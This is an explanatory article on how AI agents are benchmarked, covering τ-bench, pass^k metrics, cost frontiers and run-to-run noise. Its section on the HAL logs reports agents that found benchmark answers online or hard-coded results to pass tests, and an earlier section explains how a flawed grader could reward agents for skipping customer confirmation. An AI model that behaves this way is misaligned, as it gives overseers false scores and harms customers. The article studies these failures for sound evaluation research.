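# Evaluating and benchmarking AI agents built from foundation models and reinforcement learning

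## What is being tested when an agent is benchmarked?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps, using a large AI model to choose each one. Agents repair software, operate websites and handle customer requests. To compare them, developers and outside testers run them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in a controlled software setting with automatic scoring. The result is usually the share of tasks the agent completed.

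Developers use benchmark scores to check that a new version has not got worse, customers use them to choose a product, and researchers use them to try to judge how far the field has come. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) trace many of the current confusions about benchmarks to people treating these aims as interchangeable. They consider the researchers' use the most fragile, since there is no accepted definition of abilities such as reasoning, even in humans.

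### Agents compared with models that answer questions

The model inside an agent is a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Here it is usually a language model, which only produces text and so cannot open a file or cancel a flight by itself. The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control code around the model that turns its text into actions. If the model writes a flight search in the agreed format, the scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model ends the task or reaches a step limit.

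An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, so a benchmark score measures the two together. Terms for the scaffold vary. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through typed commands, calls the layer between the model and the machine a "harness", a word that other researchers reserve for the software that runs the test.

Testing a model on questions is simpler than testing an agent. Every model answers the same questions once, the tester compares the answers with a key, and no answer changes the next question. An agent's actions do change what comes next. For example, a search brings up some flights and leaves out others, and a cancelled booking stays cancelled. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines interactive evaluation by this dependence. Under its definition, a long dialogue does not qualify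 if its author fixed every prompt in advance, but a short task with a single tool call can qualify if the tool's reply changes what the system has to deal with afterwards.

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task. Its trajectory is the full record of the model's messages and actions and the environment's replies. A single run often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models process), according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), so there is far more to judge than one answer.

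### Reinforcement learning and verifiable rewards

Developers increasingly train these models with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system acts, receives a score and adjusts. The environment is the software the agent acts in, such as a code repository, a website or a simulated customer database. Its state is its full condition at a given moment. An action reads or changes the state and returns an observation. The reward is a number that measures how well the agent did. The policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on what the agent has seen so far. In a language-model agent, the model is the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected reward.

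The same vocabulary describes benchmarks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated customer service, defines each task with a state space S, an action space A and an observation space O. A transition function T: S × A → S × O gives the next state and observation for each state and action, and a reward function R: S → [0, 1] scores the result. The agent sees only what its tools return and what the customer writes, not the state itself, so the task is a partially observable Markov decision process.

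A verifiable reward is a reward that an automatic check computes, for instance by running unit tests, small programs that test whether a piece of code behaves as it should. A common recipe samples several attempts at the same task, scores each one, and shifts the model towards the attempts that beat the average:

change in parameters ∝ Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log π(yᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, r̄ is the mean reward over all attempts, and yᵢ is the text the model wrote in attempt i. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that text more likely. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the two successes. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

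### The parts of a benchmark

An agent benchmark consists of a task set, an environment, an evaluation harness, a grader and a rule for combining the grades into one score.

El Filali and Bedar count the tools and the environment's starting state (the file system, caches and any mock services) as part of a task's input, along with its wording. They mention tasks that omit a file path the grader relies on. An agent can fail such a task by guessing wrong about where to save its work, however capable it is.

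The evaluation harness is the software that sets up tasks, runs the agent, calls the grader and records the score. Kapoor and colleagues built one that covers nine benchmarks and is separate from the scaffold. A scaffold only has to expose one function, which takes a task's input and returns the agent's responses, so the same tasks can run with different scaffolds. The team used the harness for 21,730 runs with nine models, for about $40,000, or just under $2 a run.

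The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded, and the result depends heavily on what it examines. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's attempt, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

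Most benchmarks grade only the outcome. Xuan and colleagues mapped a representative set of interactive benchmarks and found them concentrated on task success, with few that measure recovery from mistakes, even though the trajectories are available to inspect. Two agents that reach the same final state get equal marks, even if one took a dangerous detour.

The final score is usually the average of the verdicts over all tasks. This average estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds, written pass@1. Other formulas estimate the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, or that all of them do.

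### One airline task from request to verdict

τ-bench has all these parts on a small scale. Its airline environment is a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, which the agent can reach only through 13 tools. Six of the tools write to the database. The agent also receives the airline's rulebook (the benchmark's own name for it is "policy", which has nothing to do with the policy of reinforcement learning). A second language model plays the customer and works from an instruction that the agent never sees. There are 50 such tasks.

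In one task, the customer, Mia Li, wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy and not before 11 am. She prefers a direct flight but accepts one stop, and she wants the lowest price. She has three bags, wants no insurance, and would like to pay with her two travel certificates. If the airline accepts only one, she prefers to use the larger and put the rest on her card ending in 7447. The simulated customer is also instructed to give information only when asked.

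In the run that Yao and colleagues print, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, a customer asks for a flight from New York to Seattle and gives no other details. The agent asks for her user ID, then for the date, cabin, passengers and insurance. It looks up her profile, which lists two certificates worth $100 and $250, two credit cards and a gold membership. It searches for direct flights and finds two, at 1 am and 6 am. The customer then mentions for the first time that she will not leave before 11. The agent searches for routes with one stop and finds four itineraries, two of which leave at 7 am. It offers the other two, which cost $255 and $261, and she chooses the cheaper one. She asks to use both certificates. The agent replies that a reservation can take only one, proposes the $250 certificate plus $5 on the card, and calls the booking tool after she agrees.

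When the run ends, the grader compares the database with the one that a correct run would produce. The task's annotation, also hidden from the agent, specifies the one change that a correct run must make: a one-way economy booking for Mia Li on flights HAT136 and HAT039, with $250 from the certificate and $5 from the card, three bags at no charge, and no insurance. The reward is r = r_action × r_output. The first factor is 1 if the two databases are identical and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information that the annotation lists, such as a refund amount that the customer wanted to know. The annotation for Mia Li's task lists none, and the databases match, so the run scores 1.

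The score would have been 0 if the final database had differed in any way, for example if the agent had booked the $261 route, charged the whole fare to the card, or entered one bag as paid. The wording of the conversation and the number of searches don't affect the score. This works because the annotators revised each instruction between trial runs until they believed it allowed only one final state.

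The comparison can still be wrong in either direction. Yao and colleagues note that an agent can score 1 even if it breaks the rules by skipping the customer's explicit confirmation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the opposite error, in which Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the rules of a flight-booking task from the successor benchmark, τ²-bench. The run counted as a failure, although it left the customer better off.

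Yao and colleagues also repeated the test with the rulebook deleted from the agent's prompt. GPT-4o's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while the weaker GPT-3.5's fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%. On the retail tasks, whose rules are closer to common sense, GPT-4o lost only 4.4 points. So the airline tasks test whether a capable model follows unfamiliar rules, while the retail tasks seem mostly to test sensible use of tools. GPT-3.5's few successes on either set owed little to the rulebook. These models are long out of date, but the finding is at least as much about the tasks as about the models.

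### The same environment as training ground and test

Mia Li's task supplies a starting state, a set of tools, a simulated customer and an automatic verdict of 0 or 1. Training an agent by reinforcement learning requires the same things. A developer can therefore use the same software to test an agent, by only recording the verdict, or to train one, by also putting the verdict into the update formula given earlier.

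*MUA-RL* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools while talking to a user, and evaluates them on τ-bench and τ²-bench. For agents that type commands in a terminal, Bin and colleagues list Terminal-Bench, CLI-Gym, Endless Terminals and TermiGen as projects that use terminal tasks for training or testing.

If a fixed question set leaks into training, a model can memorize the answers. With environments, practice can raise the score even if every test task stays secret. For example, a benchmark might use 50 tasks to test customer service at a simulated airline. A developer could write thousands of new tasks with the same airline, tools, rulebook and grader. A model trained on them would probably do better on the 50 test tasks without having seen any of them. Some of that gain would come from skill at serving customers and some from familiarity with this one airline, and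 the score alone can't show how much came from each.

Training can also teach an agent behaviour that the grader rewards by mistake. The missing check for the customer's confirmation lets some careless runs pass a test. If the same grader is used in training, an agent that skips the confirmation earns the same reward in fewer turns, with fewer chances for the conversation to go wrong, so the updates can favour skipping it.

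Even with no training involved, an environment measures an agent less consistently than a list of questions does. τ-bench's database responds identically every time, but the simulated customer's words vary, so the same agent faces a somewhat different conversation on each run. Flaws in the task can also cause failures. When Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail runs by GPT-4o, they traced four to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction. Question sets can contain such errors too, but a checker can compare each question with the answer key, whereas an error in an environment may surface only many steps into a conversation.

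### The main benchmarks in late 2026

A task that every agent passes or every agent fails is useless for ranking agents or training them. Benchmarks therefore become less useful as agents improve, and El Filali and Bedar argue that the time it takes for a benchmark to go from impossible to saturated has shrunk from years to months. They cite advice from Ofir Press, a creator of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, that a benchmark is already obsolete if the top model scores 80% at launch, and that a good one should start with a top score between 0.1% and 10%.

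ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must work out, met that standard. When it was released in March 2026, no leading model scored above about 0.5%.

Faulty tasks also make benchmarks less useful. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, rated SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection from SWE-bench, "Flawed" in September. Of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, 24 have known problems in grading or specification, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page at Princeton. The developers released τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026, according to Barres, one of them. The newest version includes repairs to the airline tasks and, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026), has 375 tasks in four domains. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports in its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, that GPT-5.2, the best model at release, had a success rate of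 about 25% on the new banking domain, and only 40% when testers gave it the exact documents it needed. Stronger models have come out since then.

New versions of Terminal-Bench have also left room for higher scores. On version 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 33.8%. GAIA, WebArena and OSWorld date from 2023 and 2024. At the pace El Filali and Bedar describe, they are doubtful measures of the newest agents, though they can probably still separate weaker or cheaper ones.

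| Benchmark | What the agent does | What decides success | Still informative in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the subsets Verified and Verified Mini | Edits a code repository to resolve a real reported issue | Unit tests on the edited code | Little at the frontier; Epoch AI rates Verified "Flawed" |
| τ-bench, τ²-bench, τ³-bench | Serves a simulated customer through database tools, under a rulebook | Mainly a check of the final database | Original airline set: no. τ³ banking: yes at its March 2026 release |
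| GAIA | Answers questions that need web search and reasoning | Match with a short reference answer | Doubtful at the frontier; questions from 2023 |
| WebArena | Carries out tasks on working copies of websites | Programs that check the answer or the site's final state | Doubtful at the frontier; tasks from 2023 |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard | Scripts that inspect the machine's final state | Doubtful at the frontier; tasks from 2024 |
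| Terminal-Bench | Completes technical jobs by typing commands | Tests on the final state of the machine | Yes, in recent versions; 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol on 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Works out and plays unfamiliar games without instructions | Levels completed, with credit for needing few actions | Yes at its March 2026 release; newer models may have used up much of the room |

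## Which numbers describe performance on one benchmark?

A pass@1 of 50% means that a single attempt succeeds half of the time on average. The agent might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest, or it might solve every task half of the time. These two kinds of agent suit different jobs, and a tester can only tell them apart by running each task more than once.

Two other metrics use the repeated runs. Pass@k, which comes from tests of code-writing models, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k, read as "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in the τ-bench paper because customer service needs an agent that gets the same request right every time.

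### Estimates from repeated runs

Suppose a tester runs each of N tasks m times, and the agent succeeds cᵢ times on task i. The estimates are:

pass@1 = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢ / m

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, which is zero if b is larger than a, and k can't exceed m. The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures, and the fraction in the pass^k formula is the share that contain only successes. With k = 1, both formulas reduce to pass@1.

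The table shows two agents that each made ten attempts at three tasks.

| | Successes in ten runs on tasks A, B, C | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10, 5, 0 | 50% | about 67% | about 33% |
| Agent 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Ten runs contain 252 different groups of five. If five of the ten runs succeeded, one group contains only successes and one contains only failures. The task therefore scores 1/252 on pass^5 and 251/252 on pass@5. Averaged over the tasks, agent 1's pass^5 is (1 + 1/252 + 0)/3, and agent 2's is 1/252.

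Raising the observed success rate to the power k is simpler, but it overestimates pass^k on average. An agent with a true 50% chance of success on a task has a true pass^5 of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. Over many repetitions of a ten-run test, the formula above averages 3.1%, while (c/10)⁵ averages 6.7%. A single estimate from the formula can still be far off. If agent 2's true chance of success is 50% on each task, its true pass^5 is 3.1%, rather than the estimated 0.4%.

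The formulas also assume that the attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this holds only if earlier attempts leave the outside world unchanged. A tester who forgets to restore the airline's database after each run breaks the assumption, since the first run may have taken the last seat. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) considers attempts that share a hidden condition. In that case, pass^k is at least R^k, where R is the overall success rate, and it can be much higher. If an agent always fails on the half of days when a server is down and always succeeds on the others, five attempts on one day all succeed with probability 50%, although R⁵ is only 3.1%. The paper recommends comparing the two numbers and investigating any large gap before treating the runs as independent. A gap also appears if some tasks are much harder than others, as for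 agent 1, so it is better evidence of dependence when the tester compares the numbers task by task.

Real agents fall between the two in the table. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent, built on the open coding model DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, the same pass@1 would imply a pass@5 of about 88% and a pass^5 of about 0.5%. So it solved some tasks dependably and many hardly ever, with mixed results over five attempts on the remaining 37% or so. An agent built on a larger model, Devstral-2, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same three measures, which leaves about 27% of tasks with mixed results.

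### Retries with a checker, or one unattended attempt

Pass@k suits work where a correct result can be recognised and a failed attempt does little harm. For example, a programmer with good unit tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes. Agent 2 is by far the better choice for such work.

The same applies to some attacks on software. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have brought it to about 96%, so most of its failures must be on tasks that retries rarely fix. The four-attempt figure is more relevant for judging risk, since an attacker can discard failed attempts.

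Without a checker, a high pass@5 is of little use, because the user doesn't know which of the five results is right. If a customer-service agent charges the wrong card, a second attempt doesn't undo the first. Pass@1 is the chance that one unattended attempt works. Pass^k is the better guide if the agent will handle the same kind of request repeatedly and every failure matters. An operator could give agent 1 the tasks it always solves and leave the others to staff, but agent 2 has no task it can do unsupervised.

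*AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for maintaining industrial equipment, adopts pass^k on the grounds that plants need consistent behaviour and retrying is impractical. By default, however, it reports pass^1, which is identical to pass@1 and doesn't measure consistency.

As k grows, pass@k approaches 100% on any task that the agent can solve at all, and pass^k approaches zero on any task that it sometimes fails. Bjarnason and colleagues call the two metrics an optimistic and a pessimistic bound, which is true only for the chosen k. They advise testers to report both along with pass@1, as some recent benchmarks do. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests analytical work in several stages, each agent in the reliability analysis made three attempts per task, so m = k = 3 and both formulas reduce to counting tasks. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in all three attempts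 on 31% of tasks and in at least one attempt on 54%. On another group, GPT-6 Astra's two figures were equal, which means that it solved each task in all three attempts or in none.

### Partial credit and full completion

These metrics count each run as either a success or a failure. For long tasks, a grader can award partial credit instead. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 108 desktop computer tasks and reports both kinds of score. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, react to an email that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency. The grader checks the final state of the machine against a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task on average,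 and ignores the order in which the agent met them.

*RSIAgent* (2026), a paper that tests its own agent on this benchmark, gives the formulas. If sᵢ is the credit for task i, from 0 to 1, then:

partial score = 100 · Σᵢ sᵢ / N

binary score = 100 · (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

XLANG Lab adopted partial credit because binary scoring gives zero both to an agent that achieves nothing and to one that misses only a final check. Partial and binary scores can differ widely even for a careful agent. If an agent had a 97% chance of meeting each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, independently of the others, its partial score would average 97%, but it would complete only 44% of the tasks.

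The best agent in the paper, which used Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, so it earned an average of about 43% of the credit on the tasks it didn't complete. On the longest jobs, completion fell towards zero while partial scores stayed high. The paper treats full completion as its main metric, which seems right for delegated work, since an expense claim isn't reimbursed unless someone submits it. Partial scores are more useful to developers, who need to see progress among agents that rarely finish a task, and to users who plan to finish the job themselves.

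In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a figure its table labels "offline set, partial score". The paper's 20.6% is a full-completion score, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest a threefold improvement in about three months. The paper's partial score of 54.8% is a closer comparison, but still not a fair one, because the offline set contains only the 82 tasks that work without internet access, and it comes from a revised release of August 2026. OpenAI's table has no full-completion score for Astra, so the announcement doesn't show how many of the tasks Astra finishes.

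### Cost and the Pareto frontier

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), for which Kapoor and colleagues built the evaluation harness described earlier, publishes a dollar cost next to each accuracy. Princeton University's *About HAL* asks what it means for an agent to be 1% more accurate than another if it is also ten times as expensive.

A simple way to combine the two is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* requires the total to include failed attempts, recovery from errors and the time people spend on review. In the example with two agents, suppose that a checker stops each task at the first success or after five attempts, and that the observed success rates are the true ones. Agent 2 then needs about 2 attempts per success. Agent 1 needs about 4, because it makes five attempts at the task it never solves.

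Cost per success favours cheap agents that solve only easy tasks, so HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, which consists of the agents that no other agent beats on both. On HAL's live leaderboard, the three most accurate agents on AssistantBench, a set of web-search tasks, use the same scaffold with different OpenAI models:

| Model | Accuracy | Cost of the benchmark run |
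|---|---|---|
| o3 | 38.8% | $15.15 |
| GPT-5 | 35.2% | $41.69 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 28.1% | $9.22 |

GPT-5 is not on the frontier, because o3 is cheaper and more accurate. The other two are on it, and the choice between them depends on whether ten more points of accuracy are worth $6.

Kapoor and colleagues define the frontier a little more strictly than this. Their frontier is the convex hull, the line of best results a user can reach by splitting tasks at random between agents. Suppose agent X scores 30% for $20, agent Y 35% for $60 and agent Z 50% for $100. Neither X nor Z is both cheaper and more accurate than Y, but a user who splits the tasks evenly between X and Z gets 40% for $60, so Y is off the frontier. The line starts at zero accuracy and zero cost, since a user can choose not to deploy an agent.

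### What the HAL study found

The study spent its budget of about $40,000 very unevenly across nine benchmarks, which cover web navigation, coding, scientific research and customer service. ScienceAgentBench cost $13 per evaluation on average, while Online Mind2Web, which uses live websites, cost more than $450. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected that to cost about $20,000. For most combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, the team could afford only one run per task, so the study gives rough estimates of pass@1 and can't measure consistency across runs.

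Higher spending often didn't improve scores. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier of score and cost. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model per token, was on the frontier for one of the eight benchmarks it ran on, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it for seven of nine. An agent on the frontier can still have a low score, however. On Online Mind2Web, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 27% for $5, and GPT-5 scored 42% for $171.

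The scaffold also had a large effect on cost. In Kapoor and colleagues' main example, again from Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with the scaffold SeeAct cost $171. Claude Sonnet 4 with the scaffold Browser-Use cost $1,577, about nine times as much, and was about two points less accurate. These agents differ in both model and scaffold, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either, but the study also compared the scaffolds using the same model. With Sonnet 4, Browser-Use cost six times as much as SeeAct and scored three points higher. With GPT-5, it cost four times as much and scored ten points lower.

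The team also compared different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model may write to itself before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more effort gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract overstates this as effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", because the 21 include ties. Chance alone would produce a similar split if effort made no difference. The finding is therefore better evidence that extra effort did not reliably improve these models' accuracy than that it reduced it. For the Claude models, "high" effort also meant a limit of only 4,096 tokens. In the more recent *OSWorld 2.0* tests, the agent with the highest completion rate used more than five times as many tokens as GPT-5.5, whose completion rate levelled off near 13%.

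Some results changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from October 2025, o4-mini scored 27% on ScienceAgentBench at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Kapoor and colleagues report 30% for both models. They also found that scaffolds written for one benchmark usually beat their general-purpose scaffold, for example with 11 of 12 models on SWE-bench Verified Mini.

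Results on the live leaderboard weaken that last finding. Agents using the general-purpose scaffold now hold the top three places on GAIA. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the best agent with the benchmark's own scaffold scored 51.1% for $412. Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, scored 77.8% for $87. After correcting grading errors by hand, the team raised that score to 95.5% and declared the benchmark solved. On SciCode, o4-mini with a simple scaffold scored 9.2% for $1.74, while o3 with a tool-using scaffold cost $111 for the same score. The leaderboard now covers 26,597 runs, but the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so the results describe agents from 2025.

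### What happens when prices change

Dollar costs go out of date when prices change. OpenAI has cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release. HAL uses prices from September 2025, so its $15.15 for o3 on AssistantBench presumably reflects the cut. At the original price, the same run would have cost about $76, and GPT-5, at $41.69, would have been on the frontier among the three models in the table, with no change in how either model behaved.

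Kapoor and colleagues reply by also publishing token counts and making prices easy to update in their software. The choice of unit affects which models are on the frontier. Claude Opus 4.1 is on the frontier of accuracy and tokens for three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars for only one.

Token counts can also mislead, because they treat a token from a large model as equal to one from a small model. At HAL's prices, a million output tokens cost $75 from Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 from Gemini 2.0 Flash. That difference matters to buyers, and at least part of it probably reflects how much computing power each model needs. The most durable record would be separate counts of input tokens, output tokens and cached tokens (input that the provider has already processed and charges less for), because anyone could use them to calculate the cost at current prices. HAL's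 figures for the coding scaffold SWE-Agent ignore the discount for cached tokens and so overstate its cost.

Dollar figures are still useful if they include a date. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the organisation's standard setup, and 99.9% for $19,000 with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The price per token was presumably the same in both tests, so a later price cut would lower both costs without changing the comparison.

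Time per task is another measure of performance. OpenAI estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. HAL has no dependable timings because it runs hundreds of tasks in parallel, and the machines and providers add their own delays.

### What the logs contained

Accuracy and cost don't show how an agent reached its result, so Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search the trajectories for specific kinds of behaviour, using a tool called Docent. The main analysis covers 1,634 trajectories from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench.

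Agents passed some tasks without solving them. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents sometimes wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

The score did not distinguish between kinds of failure. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. An agent that leaks a customer's card number gets the same zero as one that declines to answer, although businesses would prefer the second. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle outside its control, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. On AssistantBench, which instructs agents not to guess, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes failed because it withheld a correct answer it wasn't sure enough about.

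Agents that checked their work, for example by writing a test for their own code, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Those that corrected a mistake midway were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. These are correlations, and easier tasks may give agents more chances to check and repair their work. The team also can't tell whether an agent would have succeeded without a given error or would only have failed later.

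The search also found a serious fault in the study itself that was not visible in the accuracy figures. The official τ-bench code includes a scaffold that shows the agent a few worked examples, and some of these came from the test set. The team discarded all its runs with this scaffold, which had cost about $1,000.

Docent's error rate is only partly known. The researchers read at least 30 flagged trajectories for one behaviour on each of the three benchmarks to see how many flags were right. They didn't measure how many cases the tool missed, so shortcuts and harmful actions may be more common than they counted.

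## How many runs does it take to tell two agents apart?

If one agent solves 62% of 500 tasks and another solves 60%, the second may still be the better agent. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that each agent must attempt every task about nine times for a tester to reliably detect a true gap of two percentage points, and about 36 times for a gap of one point. Most published scores are based on a single attempt per task.

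### What error bars cover

Chance affects an agent's score in three ways. The benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks of its kind (task noise). The agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next (run noise). And repeating the training with a different random seed, which sets things such as the order of the data, would produce a somewhat different model (training noise).

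Published error bars cover task noise, run noise or both, and readers often can't tell which. Scale AI prints a margin without a label, and Anthropic has described its bars only as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Taken literally, that means resampling the attempts at each task while keeping the tasks the same, which would cover only run noise. The blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* notes that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. It also objects to bars that show one standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time. A 95% confidence interval is about twice as wide.

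Error bars almost never include training noise, because measuring it means training the same model several times, and few developers would pay for that with a large model. The available figures come from small models and are inconsistent. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent. Scores varied by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks, and the paper attributes most of this to noise in the evaluation rather than the training. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter tool-using model from two starting points, with three seeds each. The standard deviation of the final accuracy was 0.2 points for one starting point and 1.1 for the other. In the fine-tuning project behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training noise was about twice the ±3.4 points of sampling error expected on a 1,000-question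 benchmark.

Anyone who claims that one training method beats another has to account for training noise, as researchers found earlier when they compared algorithms on Atari games with only a few training runs each. A customer choosing between two released models can ignore this noise because those models are already trained.

### Ten benchmark runs of the same agent

To measure run noise on SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues combined three open models with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They tested each of the six agents at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the model should always pick the most likely one. They ran the benchmark ten times in each of the 12 configurations, which gave 60,000 trajectories. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the ten runs.

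| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

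The gap between the best and worst of ten benchmark runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by two points or more about a third of the time. So a two-point improvement measured from one run of each version could easily be luck.

Temperature 0 did not remove the variation. The standard deviation rose for four of the six agents and fell for none, although ten runs are too few to show that the rise is real. The variation remains because the software that runs the model adds up long lists of rounded numbers in an order that depends on the hardware and on which other requests it is processing. A different order gives slightly different rounding, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

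Lowering the temperature also changed the agent under test, with DeepSWE-preview losing 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using temperature to reduce noise and gives an example where it doesn't help. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The noise between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single attempt before the change, so a single run's score is as uncertain as it was, and repeating the test no longer reduces that uncertainty.

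### Why small differences grow

Two runs of one agent on the same task diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues report that the first difference occurs within the first 1% of the trajectory. After that, the model is working from different text in each run, and once its commands differ, the environment's output differs too.

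In one example, the task was to make a change to Django, a web framework. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning before diverging. In the first run, it planned to search for a particular class. It searched a single file whose path it had assumed, and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. In the second run, it planned to check the source code, searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

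However, an early difference often leaves the verdict unchanged. Devstral-2's runs with nano-agent also diverged early, yet on most tasks all five attempts got the same verdict. The difference matters more when a mistake is hard to undo. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long office tasks that span several business applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one human-resources task three times from an identical starting state and earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the credit. Shi and colleagues attribute such swings to the limit on steps, since an agent that uses 50 steps on an unproductive approach to a form may have too few left to recover. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to be noisier for similar reasons, but they tested only one benchmark. Averaging over hundreds of tasks also partly cancels out the swings on individual tasks.

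### The standard error of a score

If an agent attempts each of n tasks once and solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

An agent that solves 60% of 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that in each direction, or ±4.3 points. For the difference between two such agents, the squared errors add up, so the standard error is √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 points. By this calculation, a gap below about 6 points could be chance.

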